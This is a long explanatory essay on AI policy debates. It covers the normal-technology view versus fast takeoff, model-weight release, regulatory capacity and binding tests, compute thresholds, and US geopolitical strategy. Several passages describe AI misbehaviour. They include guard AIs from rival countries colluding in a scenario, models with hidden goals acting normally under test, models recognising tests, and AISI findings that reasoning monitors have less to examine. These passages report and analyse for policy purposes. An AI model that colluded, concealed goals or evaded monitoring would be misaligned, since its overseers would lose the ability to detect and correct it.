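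Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might find out. In their view, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press become more important if people stay in control, because these harms result from people using AI for their own ends.

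To contain a superintelligence, a government might license developers or forbid them from publishing their models. Narayanan and Kapoor call such limits on who can have powerful AI "nonproliferation". They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, these limits would leave fewer people in control of it and make several of the more likely harms worse. The limits would also create a single point of failure, since one stolen model could defeat the whole system.

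Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The AI system cannot easily distinguish that email from ordinary marketing, so restrictions on the system either fail or block legitimate work. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect the employee whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The equivalent in biology is screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials, which also helps against terrorists who do not use AI.

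They think most measures of this kind would help however AI develops. These include protecting the press and labour markets, hiring technical experts into government, requiring incident reports and building early warning systems. The exception is measures that spread AI widely, such as promoting competition and open models, which could make a superintelligence harder to control. They think governments should pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

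### What changed in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thought AI's dangers were abnormal, arguing that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that their argument about misuse had never relied on slow adoption. An attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so misuse can spread quickly even if economic change is slow.

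They also specified what they oppose. They consider a measure more "extraordinary", and in need of stronger justification, if it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary tests before a model's release rank low on this scale and could give defenders time to prepare. They admit that governments have neglected resilience, and suggest this is because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

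The larger change concerns the intelligence explosion. In July, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards that point. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think institutions will limit how fast it changes society. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers by leading AI agents. This is compatible with METR's evidence that AI has sped up work at Anthropic, because AI can help a great deal with research that people still direct.

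The 2026 version is easier to defend than the original but less reassuring for planners. If the framework holds only until an intelligence explosion begins, planners cannot use it to argue that preparing for one is unnecessary, and measures that take a long time to put in place have to start while AI still looks normal.

### The reply from those who expect fast change

The AI Futures Project argues that cautious organisations do not determine the speed of AI adoption. Hospitals were slow to adopt tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their employers deciding to adopt it. AI companies are the adopters that matter most for an intelligence explosion, and they face few barriers to using their own latest models, so slow adoption by law firms and factories would not delay it much.

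The forecasters also reject the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear war as an example of a non-speculative risk, but forecasters disagree widely about its likelihood too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also take the erosion of social trust seriously, though nobody can model it precisely. In early March 2020, some people thought a global Covid-19 pandemic was too uncertain to plan for because it depended on unconfirmed assumptions, but waiting to confirm them would have used up the time available.

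This is a good argument that a disputed probability is no reason to ignore a risk, but it does not show that AI takeover is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason for caution, which this argument does not refute. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. The AI Futures Project answers that laws against biased AI might fail the same test. Either way, a policy that spends public money needs less justification under this principle than one that forbids research.

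The disagreement about resilience is harder to resolve. AI can help defenders find flaws in their software before attackers do, which is a large part of the case for making it widely available. But if the defenders' AI is misaligned, it may not defend them. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead. Resilience can still limit the damage from weaker systems, but nobody has shown that backup power and good filters would stop a superintelligence.

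### Proposals for shared ground

Researchers were trying to bring the two groups together before either essay appeared. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the division is a mistake because choices about today's systems affect which later problems arise and how well institutions can handle them.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to both labels. People who call a concern "long-term" may mean that it involves more advanced AI, has lasting effects, is uncertain, or is extreme, and these do not always go together. For example, a government that used today's facial recognition to make its rule permanent would cause lasting and extreme harm with existing technology, so someone who studied that danger would not fit either camp.

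*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage, even if nobody ever builds AGI. For example, a country whose citizens cannot agree on basic facts will find it harder to contain a pandemic. This gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about misinformation, but not a way to decide how much to spend on it.

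*Bridging the gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for when people agree on a particular policy but disagree about the deeper reasons for it. One legislator might vote to protect whistleblowers so that staff can expose a biased product, and another so that they can expose a dangerous experiment. Neither has to persuade the other, because both need the same law.

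*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by writers from both sides, set out roughly this kind of agreement in Asterisk in November 2025. It supports transparency about safety measures, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. It also says that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that their view will have failed if, within ten years, developers deploy AI that can do virtually everything people can.

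Both groups expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. The policies they agreed on have held up better, because none depended on the shared forecasts. This is a practical advantage of agreeing on policies rather than dates.

### Which policies serve both aims?

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on risks from superintelligence |
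|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals fraud, bias and dangerous advice | Reveals AI that deceives people or escapes control |
| Outside testing | Finds unfair results and weak safeguards | Finds dangerous abilities before release |
| Stronger infrastructure and disease surveillance | Limits ordinary attacks and outbreaks | Limits attacks by weaker AI and may gain time |
| Licences for a few developers | May reduce competition and concentrate power | Makes development easier to monitor and stop |
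| Open release of model weights | Spreads access and helps outside researchers | Makes a dangerous model impossible to recall |

The first three measures serve both aims only if officials design them to. A reporting system that relies on customer complaints would miss an AI system that hid its abilities during a company's internal tests. The British institute can test a model both for bias and for whether it helps people build weapons, but its staff have limited time, and in 2025 ministers told them not to focus on bias. A government can avoid some of these conflicts by giving the two kinds of testing separate budgets and staff, while letting both teams use the same legal right of access to models.

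Resilience has the broadest appeal, because it is useful even to a government whose main concern is economic competition. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal feature of complex economies. If so, the benefit that matters is the gain from AI minus the losses from incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 60 to accidents and attacks, while another adopts AI later, gains 80 and loses 20. The second country could overtake the first, because it nets 60 units a year against 40. This argument supports spending on recovery and backup systems no matter when superintelligence arrives. But Jackson is mainly concerned with futures between abundance and extinction, so such spending cannot replace work on preventing a loss of control.

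### Should developers release model weights?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model privately, modify it and remove its safeguards. Even if the developer corrects the next version, it cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

Open release of AI models has benefits for people concerned about the concentration of power. A hospital can search its own software for flaws without depending on a leading AI company, and independent researchers can study how the model works. But some present harms are reasons against open release, since nobody can stop a downloaded model from producing deepfake pornography. For people worried about superintelligence, the main objection is that release is irreversible. The AI Futures Project also doubts that wide distribution helps governments respond to shocks. It compares the problem to enforcing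 sanctions on terrorists, which is easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

The two camps are closer on restricting access to models than their principles suggest. The AI Futures Project does not want to ban open models while leaving companies unrestricted, because it expects the companies' own systems to become dangerous first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that briefly restricting access may help defenders, and cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking abilities so they could secure their systems. They consider such efforts important but insufficient, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

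The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use it. In an example with invented figures, a model can find serious flaws in common software, and defenders need six months to fix them. Open release would be worth $1 billion a month to users, but releasing immediately would carry a 1% chance, spread evenly over the six months, of enabling attacks that cost $1 trillion.

- Waiting six months costs users $6 billion and prevents an expected loss of $10 billion.
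- If a foreign developer releases an equally capable model after two months, waiting costs $2 billion and prevents about $3.3 billion.
- If the chance of an attack is 0.5% instead, waiting the full six months costs $6 billion and prevents only $5 billion.

A rival's release therefore reduces the gain from waiting but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. The calculation leaves out the value of preventing a few companies from controlling AI, which favours release, and the possibility of irreversible catastrophe, which favours waiting.

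A government could apply this reasoning by restricting a short list of specific abilities instead of open models in general. Outside testers would examine the most capable models before release. If they found an ability on the list for which defences were not ready, the developer would withhold the weights until a fixed date, and the government would have to justify any extension. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to specify where they would stop, and a short list with expiry dates is one answer. This policy would work only while testers could recognise the ability and other countries did not release models with the same ability.

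The expiry date is easiest to justify in computer security, where defenders can fix many flaws within months. Defences against engineered diseases may take years, so a temporary restriction could become nearly permanent. Nobody knows what defence would make it safe to release a model that could begin an intelligence explosion. Supporters of open models would then have to accept either a long concentration of power or a risk of irreversible harm, unless governments also limited what the companies could build.

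## Should governments build capacity first and regulate later?

A government that wants to restrict specific dangerous abilities in AI models needs staff who can test for them and a legal right to examine the models. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, April 2026) argues that governments should build this capacity as fast as they can, and hold off on strict limits until they have good evidence that such limits are necessary. Two months later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that it was time for binding rules.

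### The case for waiting to regulate

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI could arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules would suit it.
3. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait for the technology to arrive.

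One alternative is to leave AI to the market. Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer want governments to enforce existing laws and otherwise rely on voluntary standards. Nuclear power supports their case, because heavy regulation arguably kept clean energy expensive and led to many deaths from air pollution. Winter and Bullock accept much of this about power stations, but point out that almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes about as important to armies as those weapons are, governments will step in, and unprepared ones will probably do it badly. On this view, leaving AI to the market makes sense mainly for people who doubt that it will become that powerful.

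Strict precaution would forbid developers from building transformative AI until they could prove it safe. Winter and Bullock object that regulation can also do harm, and that every revolutionary technology would fail this test. Some defenders of precaution reply that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it.

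This answer weakens the infinite-loss argument, because either choice could then lead to an infinite loss, but it does not show that the two risks are equal. Winter and Bullock rely on a rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. But nobody would be here to study the record if a past technology had caused human extinction, so the record provides little evidence about that risk.

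The programme is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They think governments should accept almost any financial cost, since even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would justify its cost "a thousand times over". Whether it would depends on how much the measure could reduce risk. At $10 million per statistical life, cutting every American's risk of death by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion. A measure with a 5% chance of achieving that would be worth $170 million, enough to pay for a good team of experts but not to justify unlimited spending. A measure with the same chance of cutting the risk by one in a thousand would be worth $170 billion.

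They also argue that capacity is useful to people who disagree about nearly everything else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the American government to take over the development of superintelligence in a crash project, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid such centralisation by developing defensive technologies. If Aschenbrenner is right, the project will go better with officials who understand AI. The less centralised future Buterin wants is also more likely if a government can respond to an emergency without taking control.

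### What governments would build, and how long it takes

Winter and Bullock give lead times only for hiring, secure testing and flexible legal powers, and state them only as "years". The other entries in the last column are inferences from what each measure requires.

| Measure | What Winter and Bullock propose | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers regularly send test results and security information to a federal agency | Short for companies, longer for an agency that must learn to protect and interpret the reports |
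| Whistleblower protection | Staff may report serious dangers to the government even if nobody has broken a law | The time it takes to pass the law |
| Evaluation | More money and a firm legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body | Years |
| Security of model weights | Detailed voluntary standards, which the government could make a condition of its contracts | Unknown |
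| Hiring | Higher pay, faster recruitment and a reserve of private experts for emergencies | Years |
| Updatable definitions | An agency decides which models count as "frontier" and revises the definition | One new law, then shorter revisions |

Some of these measures would cost companies very little. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Audits and strong security would cost more, though Winter and Bullock expect well-designed audits to be a small burden.

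Whistleblower protection matters because a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock think a developer could probably have legally released, without warning, a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. California's 2025 law protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would extend protection to anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to the proper agency.

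Hiring experts is the slowest measure, and it limits the others because reports are of little use to an agency that has nobody who understands them. AI companies may pay many times a government salary, and American hiring procedures are slow. Britain funds its AI Security Institute at roughly ten times CAISI's level, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British figure far too low. A government that might have only a year should probably begin with whistleblower protection and a reserve of outside experts, since a full testing agency could arrive too late to help.

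### Would a stronger regulator be dangerous?

A regulator with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock cannot rule this out, but reply that their measures mostly help officials learn about AI rather than restrict it, and that elected politicians can restrain an overzealous agency. This reply works well for hiring and reporting, but is weaker for the "if-then" rules they also suggest, which would give the agency something to enforce.

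Flexible rules also move decisions from legislators to officials. An agency that skips public consultation can act sooner but hears fewer objections. In addition, the US Supreme Court has been limiting how much rule-making Congress may delegate to agencies. Winter and Bullock accept some loss of democratic control in exchange for speed. They argue that an unprepared government is the greater threat to democracy, because in a crisis it may have no alternative to drastic emergency action.

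A government could also use its power over AI to punish opponents or keep itself in office. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their programme, although such powers might be needed to deal with an escaped AI system. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for its position in a contract negotiation. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. That might stop a rogue official, but a government willing to break the law could ignore this rule too.

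Oversight by elected politicians offers little protection when the politicians themselves are the problem. A reader made a related point in reply to Bullock (2026), which restated the argument in July. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles much of American technology regulation, at will. The reader thought the ruling would make it very difficult to build an expert staff that could test ideas freely. The ruling also means that a new president could redirect the capacity an earlier one had built.

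Private bodies could do some of the work of regulating AI. Dean Ball has proposed a system of private regulators, and so have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Such bodies could adapt faster than a government agency and make better use of companies' expertise. But Winter and Bullock note that both proposals rely on a competent public office to license the private regulators or remove bad ones. And a group of companies that agreed on good safety standards would have no legal power over a member that broke them. Private governance could therefore reduce the number of officials a government needs, but the government would still need some.

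### Should Congress override state laws early?

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill.

Supporters of preempting state laws early have reasonable concerns. Companies offer the same frontier models throughout the country, so conflicting state rules could be expensive, and most states cannot handle secret technical information securely. Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually do most of the regulating, but they object to removing state laws before Congress decides what should replace them. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban on state rules or to fill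 the gap soon. If Congress leaves state laws alone, it can still override them later.

The difficulty of passing federal laws also counts against this argument, because Congress might fail to override a harmful state law. Winter and Bullock reply that preemption usually comes as part of a larger bill. Congress could, for example, override state transparency requirements in the same bill that creates federal ones. The record so far supports their position. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A heavy burden from conflicting state rules was still mostly a prediction.

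### The case for binding tests now

Amodei describes the earlier measures that Anthropic and others supported, including disclosure laws and limits on chip exports, as ways to "preserve optionality". He considers them "not enough", but says they seemed to be all that was possible while AI looked like an ordinary consumer product. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview changed this by showing that AI had become strategically important to states. Winter and Bullock also accept that a stronger response could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether those conditions have been met.

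Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which regulators test and can ground. A company would have to submit its models to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei offers this comparison only for "the current stage of the exponential". In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) sets out the details:

1. Developers test their most capable models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse.
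2. They publish the results, release a report on their overall risks at least every six months, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.
3. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer engages an independent evaluator, who sees the unredacted risk report and the most capable models and publishes a review.
4. A government agency can penalise a developer whose reports are missing, whose evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or whose models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

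The penalties range from fines to a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic presents the powers to block models as options for legislators, who could start with a lighter version.

OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan does not let the evaluator block a release, that most of the institutions it needs do not exist yet, and that governments would have to build many of them. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature system of independent evaluation. A government that chose binding tests would therefore need much of the capacity that Winter and Bullock want, and would need it sooner.

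Even fast legislation would leave little time. If Congress enacted the framework in January 2027, developers would have until July to engage an evaluator. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research that year.

### Too strong or too weak?

Winter and Bullock reject licensing that would allow companies to develop only systems already proven safe. Amodei's proposal is milder because a developer could build a model first, and the government would act only if something was wrong. But the proposal would still give the government a powerful means of hurting a company it disliked. Under the framework's protections, the agency might have to ask a court for each penalty, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on listed violations rather than its own assessment of the risk. Legislators could combine these protections, but any that restrains a hostile official would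 also limit how a careful official could respond to a real danger.

Other critics think Anthropic asks for too little. A draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have preempted so much state law. The June framework had called for Congress to preempt state laws only narrowly, and only if it enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

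The evaluators' independence is another weak point. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access to Anthropic as its employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

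METR has published criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed, which gives some reason to trust METR. But its access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas bank supervisors don't need the bank's permission. Gyges's objection is a strong reason to give evaluators access by law, and to let the government assign them, as the framework suggests for high-stakes cases.

### How compute thresholds go out of date

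Any of these laws has to specify which models it covers. Legislators have often set the cutoff by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules on general-purpose models above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Compute is convenient because a company can estimate it before training begins, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

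In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. A law that covered only models above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of the models that one of the leading developers released that year. Outsiders could not easily have noticed, because they have often overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models need.

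The main reason is that algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If a dangerous ability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it takes:

compute needed = *C* / 6^*t*

An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The requirement would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months.

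A fixed threshold also catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, because chips become cheaper and companies spend more. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. But if they raise it, they will miss more of the efficient models that can do dangerous things with less compute.

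Thresholds based on training cost have a similar problem. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but Winter and Bullock reasonably conclude that the bill's threshold would have been nearly obsolete within months.

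Anthropic's framework covers developers that pass a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The size test spares small firms, but would miss one that built a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, but at the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a compute threshold could be off by a factor of six by each annual review. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually work better.

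Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code. Companies could also cheat, as *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates with a hypothetical developer that trains a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

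*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised regulators to update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. That still seems right. Compute can identify the models that deserve a closer look, and tests can then show which are dangerous. Legislators would have to let an agency change the thresholds, and the agency would need staff who know when to change them.

### Would anyone recognise the danger in time?

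Winter and Bullock expect governments to act when the need becomes clear, and Amodei expects tests to identify models that are too dangerous to release. Both plans fail if a dangerous model appears safe.

In at least one case, a developer recognized a dangerous capability before releasing a model widely. Anthropic noticed how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack and set up Project Glasswing in response. Hacking ability is fairly easy to demonstrate because testers can see a model break into a system. Showing that a model has no hidden goals is much harder, because a model that has them may act the same during a test as one that doesn't.

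Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the danger of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This is worrying because the main reason for reassurance will disappear as models become more capable. The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so a fuller investigation might have found stronger evidence either way.

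The following month METR examined the danger from automated AI research, this time with extensive access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, so even informed people could not be sure whether AI had reached it.

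Outsiders had little chance of settling the question. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The review also appeared nearly four months after the date of the models it covered, a delay that could be far too long in an intelligence explosion.

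Better tests may not arrive soon enough to help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to an intelligence explosion are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as the models grow.

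Developers can also monitor AI systems while they work, and often have one model review another's actions and written reasoning so that they can stop it before it does harm. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which gives a monitor less to examine. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected when it warned of the problem in May. These results come from the institute's own tests of frontier models before release, so they do not depend on a company's account.

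This evidence shows that a government should not count on a clear warning, especially about loss of control, though it does not show that the models of 2026 were about to cause a catastrophe. More capacity would help, because evaluators with more staff, time and access could settle some of the open questions. But METR remained considerably uncertain even with extensive access to Anthropic.

A law therefore has to specify what happens when a careful evaluation is inconclusive. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that limits the agency to listed violations, the agency could act if an evaluator had too little access or found a significant risk. If an evaluator had full access and still could not tell whether the risk was significant, the developer could go ahead. Legislators could instead require the developer to show that the risk is low before it deploys a more capable model. That would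 protect better against hidden dangers, but it would come close to the strict precaution that Winter and Bullock reject and would sometimes hold back a safe model.

Such a requirement would also have to cover use inside the company. An intelligence explosion could begin with a model the public never sees, so blocking public release might come too late. Anthropic's framework requires risk reports to include internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. Its penalties apply to "deployment", which elsewhere in the framework covers both internal and external use, so legislators would need to state plainly that the agency can stop both.

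## Should a state race, deter its rivals or agree to delay?

A government can stop a dangerous model at home, but its laws do not bind developers in a rival country. RAND's September 2026 paper on the subject, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage*, describes seven strategies the United States could adopt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises them in *Import AI 473* (2026).

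| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes | People can coexist with advanced AI, and one state can gain and keep a decisive lead |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China | Coexistence is possible, and rivals can restrain themselves |
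| Preparedness | Coordinate informally through voluntary commitments and outside evaluation, and prepare to recover from incidents | Coexistence is possible, and disaster is not imminent |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds | Danger is near or coexistence is impossible, and rivals can restrain themselves |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work, and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Danger is near or coexistence is impossible, rivals will not restrain themselves, and force can stop them |
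| Continuity of Society | Build remote, self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI | Every preventive strategy has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets, competition and rapid trial and error to make AI safe | Danger is distant, or holding AI back is more dangerous than AI |

RAND thinks the choice depends on five uncertainties: how near the danger is, and whether it is feasible to coexist with AI, exercise mutual restraint, gain a decisive advantage or suppress rival programmes. The last column shows how they apply to each strategy.

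### How near is the danger?

If AI's risks will soon outweigh its benefits, RAND favours buying time and building defences. If that point is far off, or if people would be in greater danger without more advanced AI, the case for Acceleration is stronger.

Some people would favor racing even if the danger were near. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. Racing would shorten that period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of ambiguity carries a 2% chance of a major war. If racing shortened the period from ten years to three, the chance of war would fall from about 18% to 6%, so racing would reduce the total danger if it added less than about 12 percentage points of risk in other ways.

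Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners and could cause catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. It might also remain unclear after the race whether anyone has built AGI. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise could not tell whether a company's claim to have done so was true.

Racing also appeals to people who doubt that China would keep an agreement. If China will build superintelligence anyway, American restraint may only affect who builds it first. Only a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal wants the United States to stay ahead through close ties with AI companies and rules that support innovation. Segal warns that a government that oversteps would slow innovation and weaken foreign trust in American technology.

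This case is strongest if the leader is well ahead. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the AI Futures Project's work, reports that *AI 2027* assumed gaps of three to nine months between leading developers, but the actual gaps have been closer to zero to two months. A two-month lead leaves very little time for safety research. The AI Futures Project also doubts that a winner would slow down voluntarily.

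A country can compete in AI without hurrying towards superintelligence. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon, in which success depends on how widely a country uses AI. A government that accepted this view could spend more on helping hospitals and factories adopt existing systems, and would have less reason to fear a rival's announcement of AGI.

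### Can people coexist with superintelligence?

Winning a race to build superintelligence is worthwhile only if the winner can control it. If nobody can, the first country to build it loses along with everyone else. A government that believes nobody can control superintelligence should seek a Moratorium or, failing that, Deterrence.

Predd, Baker and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) that to benefit from AI, people need a way of living alongside it that leaves them meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability among rival states to make this possible. Each is of little use without the other, because a state that expects an attack is unlikely to delay a model for more tests, and peace between states will not protect people from an AI system that takes control.

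Cibralic argues that catastrophic risk limits which strategies are permissible. If so, a state would have to show that coexistence was likely before it could race.

### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so great that no rival can resist. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead might grow into one. The first country to automate AI research improves its systems faster than anyone else, uses them to interfere with rival programmes, and eventually gains an overwhelming economic and military lead. Hamamoto reports that in the AI Futures Project's account of a race, software research reaches 250 times its present speed. At that rate, a two-month lead would equal about forty years of progress at today's pace, although factories and weapons tests could not speed up nearly as much.

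James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. To escape retaliation, the leading country would have to disable almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, because even a few surviving weapons could destroy its cities. If Fearon is right, Dominance is unachievable and states have less to gain from racing. But Fearon also thinks AGI could give many more people access to weapons of mass destruction and undermine social cohesion, and a nuclear arsenal offers little protection against either.

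Even a mistaken belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could start a war, because a state that expects to lose everything may attack first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should reduce that danger whatever course AI takes. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as submarine-based missiles, which made a surprise attack less attractive because they would survive it. Similarly, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that the rival had less to gain from attacking.

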